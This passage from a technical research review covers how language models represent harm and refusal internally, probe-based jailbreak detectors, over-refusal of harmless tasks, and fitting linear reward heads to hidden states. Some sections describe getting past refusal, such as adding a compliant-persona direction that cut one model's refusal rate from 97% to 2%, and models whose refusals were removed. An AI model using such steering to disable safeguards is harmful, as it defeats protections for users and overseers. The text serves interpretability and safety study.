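| All, with random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The middle third is within a point of the last third, and in Mistral it is better. A growing cosine does not necessarily make the two groups easier to tell apart, and the same is true of the widening similarity gap that Huang and colleagues measured for preference.

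In the last row, detectors built on random directions score 77 to 80, so harmful and harmless prompts in these benchmarks must differ in ways that almost any projection picks up, perhaps including length and style. Learned directions add about 9 points, which Mohammad and Bayazıt take as confirmation that those directions matter. But the first ten layers do only about 3 points better than random directions, so their scores are weak evidence that early layers represent harm.

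The signal also appeared at different depths for different kinds of harm. In Llama, it first became strong around layer 7 for jailbreaks, layer 14 for direct harmful requests and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the signal rises steadily for jailbreaks because their intent becomes clear gradually. But the order of the text doesn't correspond to the order of the layers, since the last token can attend to the whole prompt at every layer. Jailbreaks may instead have distinctive wording, such as long role-play instructions, that is easy to detect in early layers.

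Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested at which layers the harm direction affects behavior. Altering it where the signal rose fastest, typically around layers 14 to 18, changed the refusal rate on 200 jailbreak prompts by about 34 percentage points in Llama and OLMo2. Altering it at layer 4 or layer 30 changed the rate by only 3 to 7 points. The signal is therefore strongest in layers where it has little remaining influence on refusal. Similarly, the task preferences that Gilg and colleagues studied stay readable after the model has made its choice. Altering a random direction at the same middle layer would have been a useful control.

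### Accuracy on unseen harmful prompts

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for the middle layers. They built linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hatred, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Most of the probes used each layer's attention output rather than the residual stream. They trained each probe on 10 harmful prompts of one kind and 10 harmless ones.

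On held-out examples of the same kind, the Llama probes were about 90% accurate at nearly every layer. Shah and colleagues then combined the 55 probes into one detector, which takes the highest of their scores, and tested it on 100 new prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In Llama, the detector's accuracy on these prompts was high in the intermediate layers but much lower in the early and late layers, where it labeled too many harmful prompts as safe. A similar detector on the residual stream did worse on HarmBench but also peaked in the lower-middle layers.

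In Qwen2-7B, held-out accuracy was also about 89%, but accuracy on HarmBench was much lower and varied erratically across layers. The middle-layer peak in Llama therefore does not hold for every model.

The training sets were very small. Ten prompts of one kind will share much of their vocabulary, and a probe can easily learn that vocabulary instead of the harm. The high held-out accuracy may also reflect the small sample, because holding out a tenth of 20 prompts leaves only two for testing. If the researchers divided the data by token instead of by prompt, tokens from one prompt could appear in both the training and test sets. Their harmless test data were grade-school mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests by topic alone. A practical detector would also have to recognize harmless requests that sound dangerous.

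Comparing the two studies suggests that the amount and variety of training data affect how much the choice of layer matters. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained on a large, mixed dataset and found almost no difference between middle and late layers on new benchmarks. Shah and colleagues trained on a few narrow prompts and found a large difference, though they also used different tokens and mostly a different part of each layer.

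### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) proposed that a single "refusal direction" controls refusal in chat models. They computed it as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Intervening on this direction changed whether the models refused, which showed that its role is causal.

Later studies have adopted this method, but they do not all measure the same thing. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts requests the model refuses with requests it answers. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, contrast refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, contrast AdvBench with Alpaca. This is a contrast in harm, and it resembles one in refusal only to the extent that the model refuses AdvBench requests and answers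 Alpaca ones. In the four-vector example, Maskey and colleagues' contrast gives (4, 4), and only Reblitz-Richardson's gives (1, 3).

Researchers have also revised the idea that a single direction represents refusal. Maskey and colleagues cite work that describes refusal as a cone spanned by several directions, and Zhong and Li cite evidence that refused and answered requests separate gradually over the late layers. In these accounts, a single direction can still be enough to change a model's behavior, even if it omits much of what the model represents about refusal.

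### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues showed that language models represent harm and refusal separately by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. The only tokens between these two are the markers that the chat format adds after the user's message, and both can attend to the entire instruction.

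For each token, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless requests. They then checked which average was closer to the requests that the model had handled wrongly:

| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

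Hidden states at the end of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model answers it, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model refuses. The grouping by refusal is almost guaranteed, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token's hidden state, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words. The grouping by harm is more informative, since it shows that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

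Harm information may still be present at the end of the prompt. Llorente-Saguer's last-token directions separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.99, but in a chat model that refuses most harmful requests, a refusal signal could produce the same figure. Only the requests in the table where harmfulness and refusal don't match can distinguish the two explanations.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how adding each direction changes a model's behavior. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harm direction changed the model's answer about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while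 adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The two directions clearly have different effects. Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but this is less clear. Refusals often begin with "No", so the refusal direction may make that word more likely regardless of how the model judges harm. Wording the question so that "No" means harmful in half of the tests would separate these effects.

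Models altered to stop refusing provide independent evidence that judging harm is separate from deciding to refuse. In four model families, Llorente-Saguer found that harm was as easy to detect in versions whose refusals others had removed as in the original chat models, with AUROC differences of at most 0.003. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal harm signal.

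Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harm signal. It was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Llama Guard 3 did better on ordinary prompts. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, it caught 93% of harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones, while Latent Guard caught 58%. The harm signal is useful for detecting requests whose wording hides the harm, but it is not sufficient as a classifier on its own.

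### How far apart the two directions are

Reblitz-Richardson extended the result to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The cosine between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction downstream was 0.16, an angle of about 81°. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the overlap is small but probably not zero.

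In the same model, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions varies widely with the choice of token and contrast. Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the end of the instruction, using groups of requests that largely overlapped, and found a cosine of 0.98 after rescaling each entry to the same spread. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49. A cosine between "harm" and "refusal" therefore means little unless the study also reports the token and groups used to compute each direction.

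### When harm and refusal signals appear in training

Language models seem to learn to recognize harm before developers train them to refuse. Llorente-Saguer's directions worked about as well in models trained only to predict text as in their chat versions. In three of the four model families, a direction fitted to the text-prediction model also worked in the chat version, with AUROC falling by at most 0.01.

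Refusal appears to come mostly from later training. In OLMo-3, whose developers publish intermediate versions, Reblitz-Richardson applied the refusal contrast to the model before and after chat training. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, about twice what a matched random direction would reach. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late versions from before chat training, so the early direction did not gradually turn into the later one. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the low similarity, because directions computed from different halves of the data agreed almost perfectly.

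However, a low cosine doesn't prove that the earlier version lacked the information. In Gemma-3, chat training rotated the harm direction by 73°, but the old direction still had an AUROC of 0.92 in the chat model. It would help to run the same test for refusal by applying the early OLMo-3 direction to the chat model and measuring how well it separates refused from answered requests when both groups are equally harmful.

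### What the decision to refuse depends on

Even if refusal develops late in training, it could draw on everything the model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of matched requests that had opposite moral verdicts. For each pair, the experiment swapped only the part of the two requests' hidden states that lay along 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions for moral content. The table shows how much of a full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced.

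| Moral directions exchanged | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Exchanging more directions of moral content kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three directions. Exchanging the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, as much as any larger set did. Reblitz-Richardson infers that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the moral content the model represents.

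The leveling-off is better supported than the gap between the two columns. The leveling-off appeared in both batches of request pairs, but the 95% interval for the related difference in effects (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. OLMo-3 also refuses few harmful requests of this kind, about 17% at the highest severity, so its refusals may not represent those of other models.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, exchanging the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while exchanging the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Its refusals seem to draw on broad moral content. Results for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to settle the matter, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. A refusal direction may therefore capture different things in different model families.

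The models also settled the decision at different layers. In Llama, replacing a harmful request's states with those of its harmless counterpart consistently lowered the refusal signal before about layer 15 of 32, but no longer did so at layer 16. In OLMo-3, the same replacement still lowered the signal at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision. A study that replaces states at only one layer could therefore mistake a difference in layer for a difference in mechanism.

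### Refusals of harmless requests

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless tasks because the text they are to work on sounds dangerous. A user might ask for a translation of an alarming sentence, or for an analysis of its sentiment. Maskey and colleagues studied such over-refusals in Llama-3.1-8B across several tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and decoding simple ciphers. They computed two directions at each layer:

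harmful refusal = mean(refused harmful) − mean(answered harmless)

over-refusal = mean(refused harmless) − mean(answered harmless)

At layer 17, the cosine between the two directions was 0.41, which Maskey and colleagues describe as partial overlap. This overlap may only reflect the fact that both directions start from the same average, that of the answered harmless requests. If the three averages were equally far apart, the two directions would form two sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine of 0.5, so a value of 0.41 doesn't require the two kinds of refusal to have anything in common.

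Maskey and colleagues found that the direction of over-refusal also changed with the task. Hidden states grouped most strongly by task at layer 12, with a separation score of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Within a task, refused and answered requests separated in later layers and much less, scoring at most 0.17. Over-refused translation requests stayed close to other translation requests instead of moving into a common region for refusals. The researchers conclude that over-refusal is a small shift within each task, and that no single direction describes it.

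Because the shift is small, its measured direction may be unreliable. Averages over few examples are noisy, and noise changes the direction of a small shift more than that of a large one, so the measured directions for different tasks would differ somewhat even if the true direction were the same. Comparing the directions from two halves of one task's examples would show how much difference to expect from noise alone. Maskey and colleagues also found that over-refusals needed more dimensions to describe than refusals of harmful requests, but mixing tasks with different instructions could explain this too.

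A probe by Maskey and colleagues could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly at layer 1, long before the model could have decided whether to refuse. They point out that the two groups came from different datasets with different wording, which is probably all the probe detected. A harm probe's accuracy at early layers therefore should not count as evidence that the model recognizes harm early unless the experiment controls for vocabulary.

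### Refusal and the model's persona

The same request can also lead to a different decision when the model plays a different role. Zhong and Li studied a direction for a compliant persona, which goes along with whatever the user wants, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding this direction to the hidden states reduced Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97% to 2%, with a smaller drop in Qwen. The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. They conclude that the model still computes the decision to refuse, but that the persona controls in late layers whether the decision reaches the output.

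Zhong and Li's strongest evidence is that removing the persona component brought Llama's refusal rate back to 97%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But the full recovery came from removing the component at the same layer where they had added it, which merely cancels the addition. Removing it two layers earlier had no effect because they had not added it yet, so neither result locates anything in the model.

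Removing the persona component two layers after its addition restored the refusal rate to 86% in Llama and 76% in Qwen, whose normal rate was 69%. When the component was removed four layers after its addition, the rates were 50% and 38%. The layers just after the addition evidently respond to the component, and its effect then spreads into other directions, so removing the component no longer undoes it.

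It is unclear whether refusal generally lies downstream of persona. Zhong and Li added the persona direction only in later layers, so it could not affect earlier layers as a real role-play prompt would. Adding the refusal direction in an earlier layer did not restore refusals, and they take this as a sign that the persona acts later. But in that test, they had added the persona direction at a later layer than the refusal direction.

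Under the intervention, 56% of Llama's replies were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text, and 42% bypassed the refusal. None of the experiment's 11 conditions added a random direction of the same size, so general damage to the model may explain some of the lost refusals. Still, the results show that the refusal rate can change greatly without a matching change along the refusal direction.

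### Why refusal is a poor stand-in for harmlessness

Researchers usually measure a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, so using it to score harmlessness would give every answer to that prompt the same score. The same is true of the harm direction at the end of the instruction. Both could still help set how much weight a reward model gives to safety, as ArmoRM's gate does.

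One could instead apply the refusal direction to the last token of each answer. It is unclear what the direction would measure there, because it comes from a token at which the model is about to begin its reply. At best, it would measure whether the answer refuses, not whether it is harmless. Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take. One answer gives the correct dose, another gives a dangerous dose, and a third refuses. A refusal score would rank the third answer first and could not distinguish the correct dose from the dangerous one, which is the main purpose of a harmlessness score. The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained only on harmless data similarly preferred refusals, even for requests that merely sounded dangerous.

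A refusal score would also reproduce the mistakes of the model it came from, including over-refusal and sensitivity to persona. A reward model is supposed to correct such mistakes during training.

*HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that couples the harm and refusal directions at positions in the response as well as in the prompt. The method is meant to make a chat model resist jailbreaks, which is a different task from judging which of two finished answers is less harmful.

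A direction for judging whether an answer is harmful would have to come from answers. One could collect pairs of answers to the same request, one harmful and one harmless, with no refusals in either group. The direction would be the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the answer. It then could not reflect differences in how harmful the requests are or in whether the answers contain refusal wording. The test set could include refusals, which the direction should score as harmless without automatically ranking them above a helpful and safe answer.

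## Fitting a linear reward head to an intermediate layer

A harm direction computed from pairs of answers would be a simple reward head, since it is one vector applied to the last token's hidden state at one layer. A preference head has the same form, but the researcher fits the vector to preference pairs instead of computing it by subtracting two averages. The backbone stays frozen throughout.

### From hidden states to a score

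As in a probing study, the researcher first saves each answer's last-token hidden state at the chosen layer. This state is not normalized as the final one usually is, and a few of its entries can be far larger than the rest. The researcher therefore subtracts each entry's mean over the training answers and divides by its standard deviation over the same answers. Otherwise the penalty on w would affect large and small entries unequally.

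The fit minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus that penalty, where Δ is again the chosen answer's hidden state minus the rejected one's, and λ sets the penalty's strength:

loss = −Σ log σ(w·Δ) + (λ/2)·|w|²

Setting the slope of this loss to zero shows what the fitted head consists of:

w = (1/λ) · Σ (1 − p)·Δ

Here p is the probability that the fitted head gives to the human choice in each pair. The head is a weighted sum of the training differences, with the most weight on the pairs where p is lowest. In the earlier example with two training pairs, λ was 1 and 1 − p was about 0.235 for both, so w is 0.235 × (3, 1), or about (0.71, 0.24).

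If λ is very large, every score is close to zero and every p is close to 0.5. All pairs then count equally, and w points along the difference in means. If λ is small, hard pairs have the most influence on w, and these include the mislabeled ones. Fairly strong penalties are therefore worth trying on data as noisy as HH-RLHF.

The right penalty strength can differ greatly between models. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, fitted penalized linear regressions to the standardized hidden states of two models, using a penalty of 0.01 for Qwen3-4B and 100 for a version of OLMo-3-7B.

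After the fit, the researcher divides each weight by its entry's standard deviation so that the head can score raw hidden states. A weight of 0.5 on an entry with a standard deviation of 50 becomes 0.01. Subtracting the means only shifts all scores by the same constant. Scoring a new answer takes one forward pass up to the chosen layer and one dot product.

Other losses also work. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, built a safety reward from hidden states and added a margin of 1 to the Bradley-Terry loss:

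loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − 1)

With a margin of 1 in the logistic pairwise loss, a pair whose preferred answer already scores 1 point higher still produces a gradient of 0.5 on the score gap, compared with 0.27 without the margin. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead labeled single answers as correct or incorrect and used the ordinary classification loss. Two losses that compare answers did about as well and sometimes better.

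### What it costs

In a model with 8 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear head at one layer has 4,096 weights. Deng and colleagues put a separate linear head on every layer. SWIFT, the method of Guo and colleagues, computes two linear outputs for every token, each from the hidden states of all the layers. The table shows the number of trained weights in each design for a model with 32 layers of this width.

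| Design | Trained weights |
|---|---|
| One head at one layer | 4,096 |
| SWIFT on four layers (Guo and colleagues) | 33,000 |
| One head on every layer (Deng and colleagues) | 131,000, plus a gate |
| SWIFT on all layers and the embedding (Guo and colleagues) | 270,000 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 8 billion |

Full fine-tuning trains about two million times as many weights as a single head, but this ratio greatly overstates the saving in computation because the frozen backbone must still process every training answer once. Deng and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each run through the data during fine-tuning takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per answer. Saving hidden states takes one forward pass per answer, or half of one if the computation stops at layer 16 of 32. For a single run through the data,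 the frozen approach needs about a third to a sixth of the computation.

The larger savings are in memory and repeated fits. A frozen 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Fine-tuning all of it with a standard optimizer typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB. The saved last-token states for all the HH-RLHF training pairs take up 2.6 GB per layer, or 84 GB for 32 layers. Once these states are on disk, trying another penalty, another layer or corrected labels does not require running the model again.

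Scoring with a middle-layer head also takes less memory and computation, because the layers above it can be deleted. A head at layer 16 of 32 needs only about half as much of each as the full model. This saving disappears if the head also reads the last layer.

Scoring a model's answers from its own hidden states takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed those states while writing. Guo and colleagues used this for Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. However, each model needs its own head, and training the model changes the hidden states that the head reads. Deng and colleagues therefore updated their heads on every training batch, and Choi and colleagues refitted theirs at every step on a store of recent answers. A separate frozen backbone avoids this problem but requires an extra forward pass for each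 answer.

Deng and colleagues report that their method needs about 300 times less computation than online training, in which the model keeps generating new answers for a reward model to score, but the saving is closer to fourfold. They estimate that online training takes 688 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and nearly all of that comes from counting 256 forward passes for each new answer. That count assumes that the model reprocesses the whole text for every new token. In practice, language models store their earlier computations, so generating an answer takes about as many operations as one forward pass over it. With this correction, online training would take roughly 8 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.1 times for their method.

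### Which token to read

Deng and colleagues compared two versions of the reward head, one using the last token and the other using the average over tokens. They used each for Best-of-N sampling with Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. Both versions were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, and tested on other datasets. Two classifiers judged whether the selected answers were harmful, and the table shows the average of their rates of harmful answers.

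| Prompts | No selection | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming | 45% | 27% | 45% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 27% | 18% | 19% |
| Salad-Bench | 52% | 31% | 60% |
| Real-Toxic-Prompts | 41% | 26% | 33% |

The last token did better than the average on all four datasets, and on Salad-Bench, using the average to select answers led to more harmful answers than not selecting. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. But Galatolo and Beloucif found no difference in accuracy between the last token and the average, as long as they left the prompt out.

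If the average includes the prompt, the score can also depend on the answer's length, regardless of quality. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens with an average score of −1, and two answers have 100 and 300 tokens, all with a score of 0. The average over prompt and answer is −0.5 for the short answer and −0.25 for the long one, so the head ranks the long one higher. Deng and colleagues noticed in examples from their untrained models that unsafe answers tended to be longer than safe ones, so this effect could be enough to reverse the ranking. Even if this isn't the cause on Salad-Bench, the average should cover only the answer's tokens.

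Averaging over a few tokens at the end is a compromise between the two. The number of tokens made little difference when Choi and colleagues averaged the last 5, 10 or 15 tokens of a model's written reasoning. Their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.822, 0.834 and 0.833, respectively.

SWIFT learns which tokens to count. For each token t, one linear output gives a reward r_t, and another, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, gives a weight g_t. The final score is the weighted average:

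R = Σ g_t·r_t / Σ g_t

If two tokens have rewards of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.7, compared with a plain average of 0.5. In sample answers, the tokens with the most extreme contributions included numbers, mathematical symbols, the word "answer" and the end-of-text marker. Guo and colleagues report that the weights improve performance. The weighting suits mathematics, where a few tokens contain the result. It might also make a harmful sentence in the middle of a long answer easier to detect than it is from the last token, but their experiments don't cover such cases.

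Another option is to append a question asking the model to rate the answer, then read the hidden state where the rating would begin. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) trains probes at this position. It also derives scores without hidden states, for example from the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. The added question prompts the model to evaluate the answer, whereas the hidden state at the last token of a plain conversation mainly serves to predict what comes next. The question adds only a few tokens to the forward pass, so this option is worth testing on the validation pairs.

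### A linear head or a small network

A small network can combine entries of the hidden state in ways that a single vector can't, for example by multiplying information about the request by information about the answer. This matters more for a head on a middle layer, because fewer layers have already combined this information.

The evidence is mixed. Kirin's small network ranked 64.9% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly, about 4 points more than the linear probe that also scored each answer separately. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also got their best results with a small extra network, although they used only the last layer.

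Choi and colleagues gave the same inputs from Qwen3-4B to a linear regression and to seven networks with one to nine layers. The linear regression's predictions correlated more strongly with the true values (0.834, compared with 0.754 to 0.814 for the networks), and its average error was only slightly larger than the best network's (0.124 compared with 0.117). The networks' results rose and fell irregularly with depth, which suggests that they were harder to train than the problem required.

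The amount of data probably explains part of the disagreement. Kirin had tens of thousands of pairs, whereas Choi and colleagues typically fitted their estimators to 4,096 examples with 5,123 inputs each. A network with 512 hidden units on a state of 4,096 numbers has about 2 million weights and loses much of the design's simplicity. The linear head is a sensible default for a few thousand pairs. With more data, a small network should replace it only if it is more accurate on validation pairs from a different dataset, because the extra flexibility also makes shortcuts easier to learn.

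When labels are very scarce, researchers can shrink the head's input. They project each hidden state onto a few dozen sparse autoencoder directions along which chosen and rejected answers differ, then fit the head to these projections. This leaves far fewer weights to learn and makes it easier to inspect what the head rewards. But the head cannot use any preference information outside the selected directions.

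### One layer or several

A researcher can use several layers instead of choosing one. Deng and colleagues score each answer with a separate head on each layer, then combine the scores with a gate, much as ArmoRM combines scores for different objectives. If the gate's weights are the same for every answer, this is equivalent to a single linear head on the concatenated layers. The gate can do more than such a head only if its weights change with the input, and Deng and colleagues describe theirs as dynamic.

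Best-of-N sampling with this reward lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 41.1% to 25.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-2-13B it fell only from 38.4% to 36.3%. Hidden states can therefore supply a useful safety reward, at least in the two smaller models, though these figures are not evidence that 32 layers work better than one.

Deng and colleagues compared their mix with the last layer alone, but their account contradicts itself. They first report that selecting answers with the last layer led to more harmful output than their method did. In the next paragraph, they write that their method performs "strictly worse" than the final layer for each category of harm. They then discuss the gap to the optimal strategy, so "final layer" may be a mistake for "best layer". Until this is corrected, the comparison is not evidence for either side.

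The optimal strategy in that comparison also sets an unrealistic target, because for each prompt it uses whichever layer turned out to agree best with the true reward. If 32 layers each picked one of four answers independently at random, the chance that at least one picked the safest answer would be 1 − 0.75³², or 99.99%. Real layers tend to agree with each other, so the effect is smaller, but much of the gap between a real head and this optimum may be luck that no method of choosing layers could capture.

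Guo and colleagues provide better evidence that a few layers are enough. They trained SWIFT on Llama-3.1-8B with all its layers, then with only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 (relative depths 0.50, 0.75, 0.88 and 1). Best-of-N accuracy, averaged over three mathematics datasets, was 74.6% with all layers and 74.5% with those four. The four include the last layer, so the result does not show whether a middle layer would be enough on its own.

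Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the last layer alone. For models whose hidden states are not public, they trained SWIFT on the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. A language model computes its logits from the final normalized hidden state with a linear function, so a linear head on the logits gets essentially the same information as one on the last layer. On the MATH dataset, this version averaged 52.8%, compared with 57.5% for all layers. This suggests that earlier layers add something, but it isn't conclusive, because a head on over 100,000 logits may learn differently from one on 4,096 inputs.

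Combining layers helps only if the researcher trains the combination. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 language models on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse of two answers looks better. The models picked the better answer 45.6% of the time. Applying each model's own output step to every layer and averaging the resulting verdicts raised accuracy only to 46.1%. A probe trained on the hidden states reached 84.6%.

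A single layer is the better choice for a first head because it takes less compute to run, its errors are easier to trace, and comparing depths requires single-layer heads anyway. A trained mix of three or four layers is a useful second model because it shows how much accuracy the first head loses by using only one layer.

### Comparisons with full reward models

Several studies report that small heads on frozen models beat reward models with billions of trained weights. In most of these studies, the head was trained on labels from the same kind of data it was tested on, and the reward model was not.

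The SWIFT paper includes a partial control for this. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems from each dataset, with eight answers per problem, and compared it with six published reward models. They also fine-tuned one of the six, Eurus-7B, on the same kind of data. The table shows Best-of-N accuracy averaged over the three models that wrote the answers and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

| Dataset | Skywork, as published | Eurus, as published | Eurus, fine-tuned | SWIFT |
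|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4% | 84.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2% | 46.5% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.2% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

Labels from the right domain explain a good deal of SWIFT's lead over Eurus. Fine-tuning on them raised Eurus by 21 points on algebra and brought it to within a point of SWIFT on GSM8K. SWIFT's remaining lead on the other datasets could come from using the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which may contain signs of uncertainty. Eurus gets only the answer's text, and a head on a separate backbone would have the same disadvantage. The fine-tuning may also have been too weak, since 48,000 labeled answers changed Eurus's score on MATH by only 0.1 points.

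Choi and colleagues compared their linear estimator with a critic, a full copy of the language model trained to predict how often the model solves a given problem. The estimator's predictions correlated better with the true success rates in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, the critic received only the problem, while the estimator also received an attempted solution. When the estimator for Qwen3-4B used only the hidden states from the problem, its correlation fell to 0.57, below the critic's 0.68 on similar mathematics data. Training the whole model therefore probably still improves predictions when both methods receive the same input.

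The broadest comparison is *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summarization, safety and ten languages. Linear probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy on pairs, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 acting as a judge without examples. The probes won only 43 of the settings, so their higher average depends on large leads in some of those.

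The largest gap was in creative writing rated by experts. The probes were 96% accurate, while the reward models were 11–15% accurate, so they usually preferred the worse text. Reversing their scores would make them 85–89% accurate, and a handful of labeled pairs would be enough to show that the scores need reversing. Most of the 80-point gap therefore measures the value of having any labels from the domain. The reward models evidently contained most of the relevant information but used it with the wrong sign.

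The *JudgeBreak* probes very likely had such labels for every setting. The benchmark's method chooses a layer by cross-validation, which requires labeled pairs, and the benchmark attributes the results to "domain proximity", meaning that reward models learn a narrow idea of quality from their training data. If the probes did have those labels, the 8-point lead shows that a small head fitted to a domain beats a general reward model there. This is useful for anyone with a few hundred labels and an unusual task, but it does not show that the probes would keep their lead in a setting they had not been fitted to.

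Mukherjee and Sitaram's results show how easily a fitted head can exploit a benchmark's peculiarities. Across eight benchmarks, probes tended to improve more on the judges' verdicts where length better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram propose using this relationship to predict when reading hidden states is worthwhile. We would also expect it if the probes had learned each benchmark's length rule, because a probe trained on a benchmark can learn that shorter answers win there, whereas the judge gives its verdict without that training.

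On LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer is 79.9% accurate. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training, the probes' accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. Shuffled labels gave 50.7%, so some real signal remained, but the probes lost more than 40% of their gain over the judges' verdicts. On HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts which answer is preferred, the probes were 55.5% accurate. Showing the judges the answers in both orders and averaging the results was 58.2% accurate and needed no labels.

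The backbone can be small. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains light classifiers on the informative layers of small frozen models, such as one with 1.7 billion parameters, to reproduce the scores that a much stronger model gives to answers on mathematics and science questions. The classifiers did far better than the small models did when asked directly, and in many cases came close to the strong judge. The paper proposes that this is because evaluating an answer takes less capacity than writing one. Since the labels come from another model, the classifiers also learn its mistakes.

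### When the choice of layer matters

Two of these studies found that almost any layer works. Guo and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states over each solution to a MATH problem and used a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer. Choi and colleagues' estimator had a correlation that ranged from 0.807 at layer 1 of Qwen3-4B to 0.834 at layer 19 of 36, across the layers they tested.

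Neither result applies directly to preference pairs, because a classifier can predict correctness across many problems by detecting which ones are hard. Suppose a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only difficulty will predict correctness with 90% accuracy, but it will do no better than chance at telling apart a correct and an incorrect solution to the *same* problem. Difficulty often shows in the wording of a problem, which the first layers already encode, so a flat curve is unsurprising. Choi and colleagues intend their estimator to predict difficulty, and its target is the model's average success rate on the problem.

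Another reason their sweep is flat is that the estimator apparently also received, at every layer, three measures of how uncertain the model was about each next token. These do not depend on the layer, and uncertainty alone reached a correlation of 0.780. The sweep therefore measures how much each layer adds to an already good prediction, and a sweep with hidden states alone might vary more.

A test of whether the layer matters for a reward head should measure accuracy only in comparisons between answers to the same prompt. SWIFT's success at Best-of-N sampling, where all N answers are to the same problem, shows that hidden states contain information about which of these answers are better. Guo and colleagues did not test this layer by layer.

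*JudgeBreak* compares answers in pairs, and choosing the layer improved its probes' accuracy by 8 points on average. That gain is as large as the probes' lead over the best reward model or judge. If it was similar for Qwen3-32B, probes without layer selection would have averaged about 70% and had no lead. The practical benefit depends on which layer is the baseline. A gain of 8 points over the last layer would be a strong argument for using middle layers, while the same gain over an average layer would mostly be a reason to avoid the bad ones.

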